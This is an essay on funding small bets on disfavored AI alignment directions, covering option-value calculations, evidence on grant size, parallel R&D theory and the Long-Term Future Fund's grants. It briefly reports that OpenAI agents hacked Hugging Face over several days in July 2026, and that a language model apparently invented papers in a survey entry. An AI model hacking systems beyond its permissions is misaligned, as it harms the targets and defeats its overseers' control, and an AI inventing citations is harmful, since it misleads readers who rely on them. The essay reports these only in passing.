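# Funding Small Bets on Disfavored Alignment Research: Grants, Calls for Proposals, Research Organizations and Lotteries

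## What a funder buys with a small bet on a disfavored direction

AI alignment research is the technical study of how to make AI systems act as their developers and users intend, including systems more capable than the people who oversee them. It is part of AI safety, which *Shallow review of technical AI safety 2025*, by the research consultancy Arb Research, defines as technical work against "large unintended negative effects on the world" from future AI systems.

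The largest group of alignment researchers works on what Arb Research calls iterative alignment. Developers train a model on a large amount of text, adjust it so that its answers fit human ratings, examples or written rules, look at how it behaves, and adjust it again. Arb loosely estimates that the equivalent of more than 500 full-time people work on this, most of them at AI companies.

Alignment research includes many smaller directions, each a family of projects that share a method and a view of how to achieve alignment. The survey team sorted the field into about 70 directions, as *Methodology* explains. The boundaries are loose, and sometimes little more than a circle of collaborators connects the projects in a direction.

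A direction is disfavored when most funders and researchers currently rate it below the leading ones, although nobody has refuted it. Refuting it would take a proof that the method cannot do what its proponents promise, or experiments that fail where the theory predicts success. Such evidence is seldom published. The survey team looked for published critiques of each direction and found technical ones "somewhat rare", though they think their search missed many. A direction's low standing therefore probably often rests on private judgments by funders and senior researchers, which outsiders have trouble checking.

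New directions are a separate case because researchers have not had time to rate them. Some win favor quickly. After researchers found that training a model on one narrow kind of bad behavior can make it misbehave broadly, an effect they named emergent misalignment, many follow-up papers appeared within the year.

Open Philanthropy (2025), the grantmaker now called Coefficient Giving, gave applicants a guide to 21 research areas. The funder starred its favorite topics and put a dagger on those it disfavored, which would face a high bar. It would still read proposals on those topics, but it advised applicants who had a choice to pick something else.

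### Four examples and where they stand

Agent foundations is the attempt to define mathematically the ideas an alignment plan would rest on, such as what an agent is and how it should make decisions. Its proponents want those definitions because trial and error may be too dangerous with an AI far more capable than people.

Singular learning theory is a branch of statistics for models, such as neural networks, in which many different internal settings produce the same behavior. Researchers use it to study how training data shape a network's internal structure and how that structure affects its behavior in new situations. In *Singular Learning Theory and AI Safety*, Hoogland (2025) compared today's AI to steam engines, which needed a science of their own before engineers could prevent disasters.

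Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI that can do most of the intellectual work people can. Research on brain-like AGI safety concerns a possible future AGI that learns as brains do, continually and guided by a built-in reward function. Researchers in this field want to know which reward function would produce something like human social instincts, and *New version of “Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety”* argues that recent progress in AI has not solved that problem.

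A guaranteed-safe AI system would produce an output, such as computer code, with a quantitative guarantee that it meets a formal safety specification. *A layman-friendly summary of alignment research* describes these methods as still in development and their adequacy as speculative.

The four do not stand equally low. Brain-like AGI safety is the clearest case of disfavor, with an estimated one to five people at work on it. Agent foundations had ten outputs in the 2025 survey, against 44 for sparse coding, a popular technique for finding readable concepts inside a network. (Output counts are a poor guide to effort, though: the survey lists fewer than 20 for iterative alignment during and after training, with its 500 people.)

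Singular learning theory may not remain a disfavored direction. The survey estimates that 10 to 50 people work on *Learning dynamics and developmental interpretability*, the heading that covers it. Then in June 2026, researchers from Timaeus, a small organization built around the theory, joined members of the UK AI Security Institute's alignment team to found a nonprofit called Sequent. Jack Clark reported in *Import AI 461* (2026) that Sequent hopes to raise an initial $100–150 million.

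Guaranteed-safe AI has few outputs but substantial government funding. ARIA, a British government research agency, put £59 million into a program called Safeguarded AI, according to Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* (2025). The Singapore AI Safety Institute's *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* also includes a subsection on verification in its chapter on developing trustworthy systems. Verification means checking that a system works as specified, and formal proof is one method of doing so. A direction that most philanthropic funders disfavor can still have government support, so a funder should ask who disfavors it before assuming that it needs funding.

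### What has to survive

A direction is alive if a team with new funding could take it up without starting over. That requires people who know the work well enough to say what to try next, code and proofs that others can use, and a record of what failed and why, so that the new team doesn't repeat the failures. At least one of those people also has to be able and willing to train newcomers, which is different from being a good researcher.

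Public output is the usual proxy for all this, though a rough one. Arb Research separately lists organizations that are active but published nothing technical during the year, and keeps a "graveyard" for directions it knows are inactive. Such lists can miss very small directions. In a comment under *Shallow review of technical AI safety 2024*, a researcher on "social-instinct AGI" pointed out that he had been listed the year before and was no longer on the list, though he was still working.

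The survey can also list work that does not exist. A commenter from AE Studio, a company that looks for overlooked alignment ideas, reported that the 2025 entry on its work listed papers that do not exist, apparently invented by a language model. The survey team spent about two hours on each entry and warns that an omission is weak evidence of anything. A funder who wants to know whether a direction is still active has to contact the people working on it.

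### Option value

Suppose two parents may have to move to another city for work next year, so they pay a small deposit to hold a nursery place there. They will most likely stay put and get nothing for it. They pay because, if they do have to move, the nursery will be full by then and they won't be able to get a place in time at any price.

A small bet on a disfavored direction mostly buys the option to expand it later if evidence turns in its favor. The bet is a grant large enough to keep the direction active but far below what its full development would cost. Its immediate results may be slight, so a funder who counts only those will usually decline. The option value is what the ability to expand later is worth, on top of those results. The carrying cost is what the funder pays each year to keep the direction active at a small scale.

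The analogy overstates what a grant secures. The nursery is certain to hold the place, but a researcher on a grant may leave, lose interest or fail to train anyone. A minimum viable grant is therefore the smallest grant that gives a direction a reasonable chance of remaining active for the grant's term.

Making a small grant now to keep open the option of expanding a direction makes sense only if that option would be hard to get later. Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) gives a reason to think it would be: organizations need time to hire and plan, so money now is worth more to them than money in two years. Coefficient used this argument to defend large grants to its strongest grantees, but it applies at least as well to a direction with three people in it, where nobody else has the training to be hired.

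Someone must also have the money to expand the direction later, and the outlook for that is unusually good. Smith (2026), in *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*, cites an estimate that the planned stock-market listings of Anthropic and OpenAI would create $370 billion in new philanthropic assets. If donors spent a tenth of that each year, they would give roughly $40 billion a year across all causes. This is a forecast, since the listings had not happened when he wrote, but some funders are already acting on it. *EA Funds is launching the Transformative AI Fund* describes the new fund as a bet that money will arrive before there are enough organizations to use it.

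But the head of Coefficient's AI safety grantmaking thinks that transformative AI could arrive within a few years. If it does, an option on a theory that needs fifteen years of work is worth much less, however cheap it is to hold.

### Who pays for alignment research in late 2026

Coefficient Giving, whose money comes mainly from Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife Cari Tuna, gives far more than the other philanthropic funders. It reports committing $168 million to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and it expected to pass $1 billion in 2026. Only part of this goes to alignment research in the narrow sense. Transformer, a news outlet funded mainly by Coefficient, counted about $12 million in technical alignment and oversight grants for 2024, roughly a fourteenth of Coefficient's broader total.

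Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) gives rough estimates for the field as of November 1. Manifund is itself a funder, an open platform where applicants post public proposals. The table shows some of the bulletin's rows. Some money appears twice because funders give to one another.

| Funder | Given in 2025 | Expected in 2026 | Size of grants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $409M | $1B | $12,000 to $160M |
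| OpenAI Foundation | none | $250M | not published |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35M | $64M | about $550,000 on average in the 2026 main round |
| Lightcone Commons | none | $45M | not yet published |
| BlueDot Impact | almost none | $11M | up to $200,000 |
| Manifund | $6M | $8M | up to $500,000 |
| Transformative AI Fund (formerly Long-Term Future Fund) | $1.2M | $4M | mostly $10,000 to $150,000 |

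The Survival and Flourishing Fund's row covers all its causes, though about 86% of its 2025 money went to AI, according to *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* (2025).

Governments contribute sums in the tens of millions. Besides ARIA's program, the UK AI Security Institute leads the Alignment Project, a funding pool that has grown from £15 million at its July 2025 launch to more than £27 million. AI companies fund research mainly by employing researchers, so the 500 people working on iterative alignment are a better measure of their contribution than any grant total.

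For a disfavored direction, access to funding matters as much as the amount. Manifund notes that Coefficient finds most of its grantees through its own research and that the OpenAI Foundation has no application route for AI safety work. It also notes that two other foundations, Macroscopic and Astralis, each have about $100 million to give this year, but Macroscopic ignores most proposals and Astralis accepts no unsolicited ones. A program officer searching for grantees is unlikely to look first in a direction that the office rates low.

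The three small open funds at the bottom of the table expect to give $23 million between them, less than a fortieth of Coefficient's total. One of them has recently restarted. The Long-Term Future Fund made 100 to 200 grants a year through 2024, but its public database shows 20 for 2025. It closed in August 2026 to make way for its successor.

Some funds also share the same donors. Moskovitz contributed $29 million of the $63 million in the Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2026 main round, and Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn contributed the rest. Both are also backing Lightcone Commons. The two funds' choices vary more than their donors do, because each fund relies on a dozen or more part-time evaluators with their own views.

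### The instruments

A funder who wants to place small bets has several ways to do it:

- A small grant pays an individual or a new team for some months of work, often through a fiscal sponsor, a registered charity that receives and administers the money for people without charitable status.
- A funder can hand a budget to a regrantor, who then chooses grants alone, subject to legal checks.
- A speculation grant is a fast early grant that one evaluator makes before a larger funding round decides on the same applicant.
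- The S-Process, which the Survival and Flourishing Fund uses for those larger rounds, turns several evaluators' separate priorities into grant amounts without averaging their scores.
- A call for proposals is a public invitation to apply for money to work on topics the funder has named, as when Open Philanthropy's *A Call for AI Safety Research* offered roughly $40 million over five months in 2025.
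- A focused research organization is a time-limited nonprofit with full-time staff, built to remove one defined research bottleneck; large institutes such as Resolution, which received $160 million from Coefficient in 2026, are a much bigger relative.
- Partial randomization means awarding grants by lot among proposals that reviewers have already judged good enough to fund.
- A follow-on grant is a later grant to a project that the same or another funder has already supported.

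### Too few approaches, or the right ones?

Sequent's founders argue that money and talent are concentrated too narrowly. They say it is unclear whether alignment will be ready in time for superintelligence, and they call the AI companies' methods "essentially reactive", meaning that the methods work but give no principled account of when they will stop working. Clark reports that the founders plan to pursue a portfolio of under-resourced bets instead. They are also raising money for that portfolio, so their argument deserves somewhat less weight.

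Their argument holds even if the leading methods are good, as long as those methods share a weakness. More money for them would then protect against the same failures again. A shared weakness is at least plausible. *You Are What You Eat* (2025), a position paper sympathetic to singular learning theory, argues that most modern alignment techniques work by changing the distribution of training data. If so, a gap in our understanding of how data shape behavior would affect nearly all of them.

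One argument against these bets is the record of mainstream alignment research. *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026) finds that as models grow more capable they also become more aligned on several measures, including compliance with their developers' written specifications, though not fast enough for the rising stakes. Agent foundations has no comparable record of measured improvement. Researchers who could work on either will mostly choose the one where they can see progress, and a funder who draws them away loses the mainstream work they would have done. Small grants also use up grantmakers' time. Coefficient Giving names staff time as its main constraint and expects to keep turning down good proposals in favor of its most important bets.

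That favorable reading of the trend dates from March 2026. In July, OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face, a platform for AI developers, over several days. The hack is a reason to be less confident in current methods, but it doesn't show that any particular alternative would have worked better.

AI safety was itself once a disfavored cause. Alexander Berger, Coefficient's chief executive, told Smith that people found it "really weird" ten years ago, and that infrastructure like Redwood Research, which helped to analyze the July hack, would not exist without philanthropy. This is an example of an early bet that succeeded, but it is a funder's recollection, and Berger did not compare it with the early bets that failed.

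A funder can accept most of the mainstream's case against a direction and still make a small bet on it. A deserved low rank is a good reason to refuse a direction $20 million, but a much weaker reason to refuse it two people's salaries. A small bet isn't worth making if a competent team could rebuild the direction from its published papers in a few months, or if no evidence could arrive soon enough to change anyone's mind about it.

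## How large each bet should be and how many to hold

The two conditions for a worthwhile small bet, that the verdict might change and that rebuilding would be slow, fit into a short calculation.

### The option value formula

Let h be the yearly chance that new evidence reverses the verdict on a direction. Let G be the funder's gain, net of the cost of expanding, if the direction can then expand at once. Let d be the fraction of G that remains if the direction has died out and a new team must rebuild it from nothing.

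If the verdict reverses while the direction is active, the funder gains G. If the direction has died by then, the funder gains only d × G. Having kept it alive is worth the difference, G × (1 − d). A reversal comes with probability h in a given year, so keeping the direction alive for that year pays when

h × G × (1 − d) > yearly carrying cost

Suppose two researchers cost $300,000 a year, h is 2%, and rebuilding would lose half the gain. The bet then pays if G is above $30 million. If a new team could work mostly from published papers and keep 90% of the gain, G would have to be above $150 million.

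This assumes that the grant determines whether the direction stays active, when usually it only changes the odds. If a direction has a 60% chance of staying active with the grant and a 10% chance without it, the grant adds 50 percentage points, and the $30 million threshold doubles to $60 million. A direction with a secure government funder may have nearly the same chance either way, so a philanthropist's grant would add little option value.

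A funder can find the carrying cost in the applicants' budgets and estimate d roughly by asking how long the last newcomer took to do useful work, or by paying a capable outsider to spend a month with the papers. But h and G are guesses. The funder could inform the guess at h by counting how many low-rated directions on a list from five years ago have since risen, though the count would be small. For G, the funder has to judge what the direction would achieve at full size and whether mainstream research would have achieved it anyway.

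Both h and G are guesses. If h is between 0.5% and 5% and G is between $10 million and $1 billion, their product is anywhere from $50,000 to $50 million a year. It's probably better to start with a proposed budget and solve for h. Someone who puts G at $100 million and d at one half has to believe that h is at least 0.6% to justify spending $300,000 a year. Other people can then argue about whether a reversal is that likely.

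Short AI timelines lower d. Suppose a direction takes three years to rebuild and, once running, yields benefits at a steady rate until transformative AI arrives. With 15 years left, rebuilding leaves 12 years of benefits, so d is 0.8. With four years left, it leaves one year, so d is 0.25. But G also shrinks, from 15 years of benefits to four, and the two effects cancel, so a live direction saves three years of benefits in both cases. The effects stop cancelling once there is too little time for the direction to produce anything even with an immediate start, because G is then zero and the option is worthless.

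The effect on h is less clear. Faster progress probably raises the yearly chance of a reversal, because rival theories can be tested sooner with more capable models, but it leaves fewer years for one to happen. At 2% a year, the chance of at least one reversal is 26% over 15 years and 8% over four. The funder also pays the carrying cost for fewer years, so the shorter period doesn't by itself make the yearly bet worse. AI systems may also take over much of the research, which is a bigger complication. Rebuilding might then take months instead of years, which would weaken the case for paying people to keep a direction going.

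### The minimum viable grant

A grant below some size mostly gives a researcher time to look for another job. Suppose a funder has $3 million to spend on disfavored directions and makes one grant to each direction it funds. The table below gives invented chances that a direction stays active at each grant size.

| Size of grant | Number of grants | Chance of staying active | Directions that survive | Cost per survivor |
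|---|---|---|---|---|
| $50,000 | 60 | 20% | 12 | $250,000 |
| $100,000 | 30 | 60% | 18 | $167,000 |
| $150,000 | 20 | 75% | 15 | $200,000 |
| $300,000 | 10 | 90% | 9 | $333,000 |

Increasing a grant from $50,000 to $100,000 doubles its cost and triples the chance of survival. Increasing it again to $150,000 raises the cost by 50% but the chance of survival by only 25%. So $100,000 is the best of the four sizes here, and a funder who made 30 grants of that size would have more surviving directions than one who spread the same money over 60.

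Grantmakers' time is a reason to make fewer, larger grants, but finding, checking and administering each grant would have to cost $100,000 before the $150,000 grants matched the $100,000 ones on cost per survivor.

The result is much more sensitive to a decline in quality down the list. The 2025 survey divided the field into about 70 directions, so a funder making 60 grants would have to fund nearly all of them. Suppose the funder ranks the directions and counts each survivor from the top ten as 1. In a gentle decline, survivors from the second ten count 0.5, the third ten 0.25, and the rest 0.1. In a steep decline, survivors from the second ten count 0.1 and the rest count 0.

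| Size of grant | Value if all are equal | Value with a gentle decline | Value with a steep decline |
|---|---|---|---|
| $50,000 | 12 | 4.1 | 2.2 |
| $100,000 | 18 | 10.5 | 6.6 |
| $150,000 | 15 | 11.25 | 8.25 |
| $300,000 | 9 | 9 | 9 |

The best grant size rises to $150,000 with the gentle decline and to $300,000 with the steep one, so a funder that trusts its ranking should make fewer, larger grants. But the reason to fund disfavored directions is that such rankings may be wrong, and if the ranking is mostly noise, the "all equal" column is closer to the truth.

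Figures for the minimum size of a bet are hard to find. *Size, Accumulation and Performance for Research Grants* reviews studies of research groups, which mostly put the critical mass at around five to eight members and found no conclusive evidence of economies of scale. A group of that size would cost far more than the $10,000 to $150,000 that the Transformative AI Fund mostly gives. But that threshold is for productivity, and a research direction can survive with fewer people.

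### Many small grants or a few large ones

Most of the evidence on grant size comes from university science. In *Big Science vs. Little Science*, Fortin and Currie (2013) studied 374 Canadian researchers in animal biology, chemistry, and ecology and evolution, all funded by the country's main funder of basic science. They compared each researcher's funding over four years with their number of papers, total citations to those papers, citations to their most-cited paper, and number of very highly cited papers.

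They assumed that impact equals a × F^b, where F is funding and a and b are constants they estimated from the data. If b is 1, doubling a grant doubles its impact, so the total impact is the same however the money is divided. If b is below 1, many small grants have more total impact than a few large ones, and if b is above 1, they have less.

For the number of papers, b was 0.40 in animal biology, 0.39 in ecology and evolution, and 0.84 in chemistry. When b is 0.40, a researcher with twice the money publishes about 32% more papers. Only one of the twelve slopes for the full samples was above 1 (1.14, for citations in chemistry), and it was not statistically distinguishable from 1.

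Fortin and Currie also compared one researcher with a pair who each had half as much money. The single researcher's best paper drew on average 14% fewer citations than the pair's best, and the pair produced 20% more highly cited papers. The pair did better because impact varied so much among researchers with the same funding. Funding explained at most 28% of the variation in impact.

*Concentration or dispersal of research funding?* (Aagaard, Kladakis and Nielsen, 2019) reviewed 92 papers, including 19 that compared grant size with performance. In 17 of them, larger grants were associated with worse performance, no difference in performance, or returns that leveled off or shrank above some threshold. The other two found that larger grants did better, but neither tested for a point at which returns begin to fall.

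The funding level above which returns diminished varied widely. Among 2,938 US grants in general medical science, performance rose only modestly above about $250,000 to $300,000 of funding and fell above about $750,000. For US mental health research, returns began to diminish only above about $4.5 million. Aagaard and colleagues conclude that grants can be too small as well as too large, but the studies provide much more evidence about the upper limit. Fortin and Currie saw hints of a lower limit at around $16,000 to $25,000 a year but had too little data to confirm it.

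*The effectiveness of Japanese public funding to generate emerging topics* (Ohniwa, Takeyasu and Hibino, 2023) measures how often researchers work on topics that are just beginning to grow, an outcome closer to the purpose of a small bet. It covers 182,810 Japanese grants in life science and medicine that began between 1991 and 2013, and counts "emerging keywords" in the recipients' papers, which are subject terms among the 5% growing fastest in the medical literature in a given year.

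Researchers with larger grants generally produced more emerging keywords, but not in proportion to the money. Total output kept pace with spending only for grants of up to 5 million yen per project ($50,000 at 100 yen to the dollar). The result was similar for keywords that became at least ten times as common over the following decade. Many of these small grants went to people without outstanding publication records.

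These comparisons probably overstate how productive small grants are. Japanese grants of this kind don't pay the lead researcher's salary, and the Canadian ones covered things like supplies, fieldwork and students. Both teams credited researchers with everything they published in the period, whoever paid for it, so a professor who would have written ten papers anyway will look very productive per dollar on a tiny grant. Ohniwa and colleagues also counted only the lead researchers' papers, to keep co-investigators' work from biasing the comparison. But larger grants tend to include more researchers, so the count probably misses more of what those grants paid for.

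Stronger researchers also tend to win more money, which creates a bias in the other direction. Fortin and Currie's best answer is to compare the same researchers over time. Those whose funding rose from one four-year period to the next did not, on average, increase their impact.

An independent alignment researcher usually has no professor's salary, so a $50,000 grant may have to cover rent as well as research. The smallest useful grant is therefore probably larger in alignment than in Canadian ecology.

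Citations are also a poor measure of success in alignment. A direction with five researchers gets few citations because there are few people to cite it, so a funder guided by citations would be following the same opinions that made the direction disfavored. Some of the work appears only as online posts that citation databases don't cover. Ohniwa and colleagues point out that papers on novel topics also tend to appear in less prominent journals and collect their citations late.

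More importantly, these researchers measured what grants produced, while a small bet is mainly meant to keep a research direction available. Fortin and Currie argue that moderate grants keep scientists and their students active in research, but they did not test this. Their finding that two tries beat one applies better to small bets, because it depends mainly on how unpredictable individual researchers are. Researchers in a disfavored direction are unlikely to be more predictable than the Canadian chemists in the study.

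The arguments for concentrating money also have some force. *Alternative models of funding curiosity-driven research*, a later review, lists several: a few scientists produce much of the valuable work, past performance predicts future performance fairly well, small groups often lack critical mass, and some fields need expensive shared facilities such as telescopes or supercomputers. Alignment research that requires training large models has a similar need for shared facilities, which is part of the case for large institutes, but agent foundations mostly needs people who can do the mathematics. Past performance is also little help in choosing among directions that have had too little funding to build a track record.

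Funding can also become concentrated without anyone intending it. *Concentration of Danish research funding on individual researchers and research topics* (Madsen and Aagaard, 2020) found that Danish funding went disproportionately to a small group of researchers and very few topics. Madsen and Aagaard think overlapping priorities and a lack of coordination among funders are likely reasons. Alignment funders who share donors, advisers and criteria could easily concentrate their money in the same way, so a funder should find out what the others support before deciding which directions to fund.

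### The theory of parallel efforts

Economists studying weapons development made a case for backing several approaches at once. *The Economics of Parallel R and D Efforts* (Nelson, 1959), a memorandum for the RAND Corporation, which advised the US Air Force, argues that the case is clearest when the technical advance sought is large, it is quite uncertain which approach is best, and a prototype is cheap compared with the whole system.

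*Parallel R&D Paths Revisited* (Scherer, 2011) retells and criticizes a worked example that Nelson published in 1961. The Air Force wants a new fighter aircraft and can choose among several designs. Building and testing a prototype costs $10 million and takes 20 months. A design has a 40% chance of proving good, in which case finishing it takes another $50 million and 20 months. Otherwise, finishing it takes another $100 million and 50 months.

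With one prototype, the expected cost is $10 million + 0.4 × $50 million + 0.6 × $100 million, or $90 million. With two prototypes at once, the Air Force pays $20 million for the tests, but the chance that neither design is good falls from 60% to 36%. The expected cost falls to $88 million, so adding the second prototype saves $2 million on average.

Scherer objects that Nelson left out an obvious alternative, testing the designs one after another and stopping at the first good one. The table compares the strategies under Nelson's assumptions.

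| Strategy | Expected cost | Expected time |
|---|---|---|
| One prototype | $90 million | 58 months |
| Two at once | $88 million | 51 months |
| Three at once | $91 million | 46 months |
| Up to three, one after another | $80 million | 66 months |

Testing prototypes one after another is cheapest if delay costs nothing. If each month of delay costs $1 million, as Nelson assumed, testing three at once is best, with a total cost of about $137 million compared with $146 million for testing in sequence. A funder that expects transformative AI within a few years should treat delay as a serious loss, and so should fund its bets at the same time instead of waiting for one to fail before starting another.

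In further calculations, Scherer found that the best number of parallel efforts rises with the value of a success and, for a given value, as each effort becomes less likely to succeed. Splitting the efforts into two rounds was considerably more profitable than running them all at once, but a third or fourth round added little. An alignment funder could therefore keep part of its budget for a second round, when it will know which early recipients made progress.

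The wartime atomic bomb program is Scherer's most famous case. US authorities at first backed five ways of producing the material for a bomb, each expected to cost about $100 million, and the perceived ranking of the five changed several times between 1940 and 1943. Spinning uranium in centrifuges was among the favorites in December 1941. The authorities cancelled the centrifuge production plant less than a year later, yet centrifuges afterwards became the preferred method of low-income countries. These were very large bets, but the case suggests that expert rankings can reverse quickly when a technology is young.

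A prototype reduces uncertainty more reliably than a small alignment grant does, which limits the comparison between them. The Air Force knows after 20 months whether it has a good design, but two years of work on the mathematics of agency may leave everyone about as unsure as before. This matters because, according to RAND's description of *The Economics of Parallel R and D Efforts*, parallel work may be a very good strategy if the early stages can reduce uncertainty substantially. *Parallel Strategies in Development Projects* separates three benefits of parallel work: better information for a decision, keeping options open, and insurance against a bad outcome. A grant that produces no information can still provide the other two, but it should then have to be justified by the option value formula alone.

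When a project does produce information as it goes, uncertainty becomes a reason to continue. In *Funding Criteria for Research, Development, and Exploration Projects*, Roberts and Weitzman (1981) analyzed a single project that a funder pays for in stages and can stop at any point. The benefit comes only at the end, but each stage reveals more about its size. Let C be the expected cost of finishing, μ the current expected benefit, and σ the standard deviation of the benefit, which measures its uncertainty. They assume that the benefit follows a normal distribution (a bell curve) and that σ shrinks in proportion to the remaining cost.

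Their rule is to take a bell curve centered on zero with standard deviation σ, average the part above μ, and continue if that average is at least C. Suppose the cost of finishing, C, is $1 million. With no uncertainty, the funder should continue only if the expected benefit, μ, is at least $1 million. That minimum falls to about $790,000 if σ is $500,000 and to about $300,000 if σ is $1 million. If σ is above roughly $1.25 million, the funder should pay for the next stage even if the expected benefit is slightly negative, because the results may be very good and it can stop if they aren't.

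The research may itself produce the evidence that changes people's minds, which is a stronger argument for small bets than option value alone. In the formula, the grant would then raise h as well as keep the direction alive. But this argument only supports directions whose next stage of work could produce a result bad enough to make the funder stop. A funder can ask applicants to describe such a result before it pays them.

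The number of bets also matters less if they all depend on the same evidence. If 18 surviving directions each have an independent 2% chance of vindication in a year, there is a 30% chance that at least one succeeds. With nine directions, the chance is 17%. If a single discovery would vindicate all of them or none, the chance is 2% whether there are nine or 18. Scherer's simulation likewise assumed independent efforts, and he warns that an organization which favors certain broad approaches will hit the same target repeatedly. Five grants for variations on singular learning theory may therefore count as little more than one bet. *The Simple Economics of Research Portfolios* says that society should generally hold several projects on a problem worth pursuing, unless the advantages of scale outweigh those of diversification.

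### If people are the scarce input

So far this section has treated money as the limit, but capable researchers may be scarcer. Fortin and Currie concluded that scientific impact is only "weakly money-limited", and suggested that differences in training, career stage, other duties or something like talent may matter more. EA Funds expects money to reach AI safety before there are enough organizations to use it, which also suggests that money isn't the main limit. If capable researchers are the constraint, a grant to a disfavored direction uses up their time as well as money, and they might otherwise have done good mainstream work.

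A funder can add that loss to the carrying cost. Suppose a $300,000 grant keeps two people away from mainstream work that would have been worth $500,000 more than it cost. The carrying cost is then $800,000, and with h at 2% and d at one half, the gain has to exceed $80 million instead of $30 million. If the two people would otherwise have left for pure mathematics or a job in finance, the funder has no loss to add. Asking them and their former colleagues is an easy way to learn what they would otherwise do.

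A shortage of people also strengthens the case for the bet when newcomers take years to train, because d is then low. The objection is therefore strongest against directions whose researchers are excellent at mainstream work and whose ideas are easy to relearn.

The shortage of people who can lead disfavored research also limits how many bets a funder can make. Suppose only ten disfavored directions have anyone capable of leading them. In the invented example, ten grants of $150,000 cost $1.5 million and keep 7.5 directions alive on average. Doubling each grant costs another $1.5 million, which uses up the $3 million budget, and keeps only 1.5 more directions alive, at $1 million each. The funder would probably do better to spend the second half of the budget on training people who could lead an eleventh direction, or to hold it until one of the ten merits a larger grant.

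## Small grants to individuals and new teams

Researchers working in disfavored directions often have no employer willing to pay for their work. A fund with open applications lets them ask for a few months' living costs without an introduction or a university post. The Long-Term Future Fund was the main example in AI safety. It belonged to EA Funds, a group of charitable funds in the effective altruism movement. Between 2017 and 2026 it made more than 820 grants totaling just under $35 million, an average of about $43,000.

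### From application to report

Applicants described their project, budget and background on a form. The fund rejected some applications immediately, and its chair assigned the rest to fund managers. A manager read the proposal, often asked for references, sometimes talked to the applicant, and settled on a grant amount.

The fund guessed that its managers wrote out a rough cost-benefit estimate for only 5% to 20% of grants. A quicker method was to compare a proposal with grants that were only just worth making. If a borderline grant costs $30,000, a $90,000 proposal has to look better than three of them.

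The chair and the director of EA Funds then reviewed the amount, and the grant had to pass legal checks. A charity can pay only for work with a public benefit, and some research plans are too open-ended to show one. The fund's payout report *December 2021*, by Bergal, Habryka and colleagues, describes a $60,000 request for six months of independent study and some side projects. The managers liked the request but sent it to a private funder, because the public benefit of independent study can be hard to prove.

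The fund published a short account of each grant after paying it. It later let grantees opt out, which attracted some good applicants who wanted privacy but gave outsiders less to learn from. Between January 2022 and April 2023, 52 grantees opted out, with grants totaling $1.41 million.

Until 2021 the fund held three rounds a year. Asya Bergal, who became chair that February, switched to accepting applications at any time. She thought this greatly increased the fund's impact, because it reached people whom funders with fixed rounds or narrower topics missed. It also brought far more work, as applications rose from 211 in 2020 to 878 in the year to March 2023.

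*December 2021* gives acceptance rates, as do two later payout reports, *April 2023* (Bergal, Zhang and colleagues) and *May 2023 to March 2024* (Zhang, Parikh and colleagues).

| Period | Grants paid | Average grant | Accepted, leaving out instant rejections | Accepted, of all applications |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Late 2021 | 34 | $61,000 | 54% | not given |
| January 2022 to April 2023 | 327 | $37,000 | 50% | 37% |
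| May 2023 to March 2024 | 141 | $38,000 | 24% | 19% |

Some of the fall came from a shortage of money. The collapse of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX in late 2022 eliminated a major source of donations, and the managers raised their standard for grants. They estimated that the new standard would have ruled out 28% of the grants they had made earlier that year. A researcher in a disfavored direction could therefore have won a grant in spring 2022 and been refused one a year later, with no new evidence about the work.

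### Pay, length and who receives the money

The managers often aimed to pay new grantees about 70% of what each would earn in industry. They wanted to spare people a huge sacrifice without attracting applicants who were mainly after the money.

Under the 70% rule, a researcher who could earn $150,000 in industry would get $105,000 a year, but she would have to pay for things an employer normally covers, such as health insurance and payroll taxes. Oliver Habryka, one of the managers, thought self-employed people need 20–40% more for this reason. By that estimate, her $105,000 is worth about as much as a salary of $75,000 to $87,500. At that rate, the fund's average grant would last her about five months.

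Some researchers cost much less than others. One grantee received $30,000 for 18 months of work on corrigibility, the problem of building AI systems that accept correction from people, while another received a stipend of $220,000 for one year. Most stipends on the fund's lists from this period ran for three to twelve months.

A fund can pay the researcher directly or pay a fiscal sponsor. Direct payment is simpler and leaves the researcher independent, but she has to do her own accounts. A sponsor can employ her, hire other staff and sign contracts, and it usually charges a percentage of the grant. In 2021 the fund gave $250,000 to the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, a charity that supports university researchers, so that a professor could hire a software developer for a year. The professor had little experience hiring or managing engineers, and the charity helped him with both.

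The sponsor is legally responsible for how the money is spent, so it can refuse work that the funder would support. EA Funds had this problem because it operated inside a larger charity that had to approve its unusual grants.

### Disfavored work the fund paid for

John Wentworth is an independent researcher who studies the theory of agents and how minds form abstract concepts. In 2021 the fund's managers, who had supported him before, recommended $50,000 for six months of general research. They also referred this grant to a private funder, in case a charity couldn't pay for some of the work. Bergal and colleagues also list $45,000 for Aysajan Eziz to spend nine months as Wentworth's apprentice. The manager who assessed that grant knew little about Eziz but wanted more people to work with Wentworth.

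An evaluator can support research directions he doubts, as Habryka did with Alex Turner's. The fund gave Turner three grants of about $30,000 between 2020 and 2022. In 2023 it gave $115,411 to a team he led and approved $220,000 for a year of his own research. Part of that research was on shard theory, which treats an agent's values as many separate influences that different situations bring out. Habryka disagreed with most of the directions Turner chose, yet he thought these were probably among the best grants the fund had made in recent years. Turner had found more in those directions than Habryka expected, and Habryka especially wanted to reward work that proved him partly wrong.

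Any funder can copy that test by asking whether an applicant has got more out of a research direction than a skeptic would have predicted, but the skeptic has to understand the work. Habryka also approved $100,000 over two years for Vanessa Kosoy, who is developing a mathematical theory of learning agents. The grant covered half her stipend, and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit long associated with agent foundations, paid the other half. Habryka had engaged little with the core of her theory and found nobody who could explain it to him simply, so he relied mainly on references. Very small research directions have few possible referees, and most of them are the applicant's colleagues.

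Other grants were much smaller. In February 2023 the fund paid $8,000 for six weeks of work on a series of posts explaining singular learning theory to computer scientists, and $30,000 for six months of research on agent foundations and related formal methods. The $8,000 grant probably helped research on singular learning theory survive more than its size suggests, since clear explanations make it easier for newcomers to start.

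### Why the managers closed it

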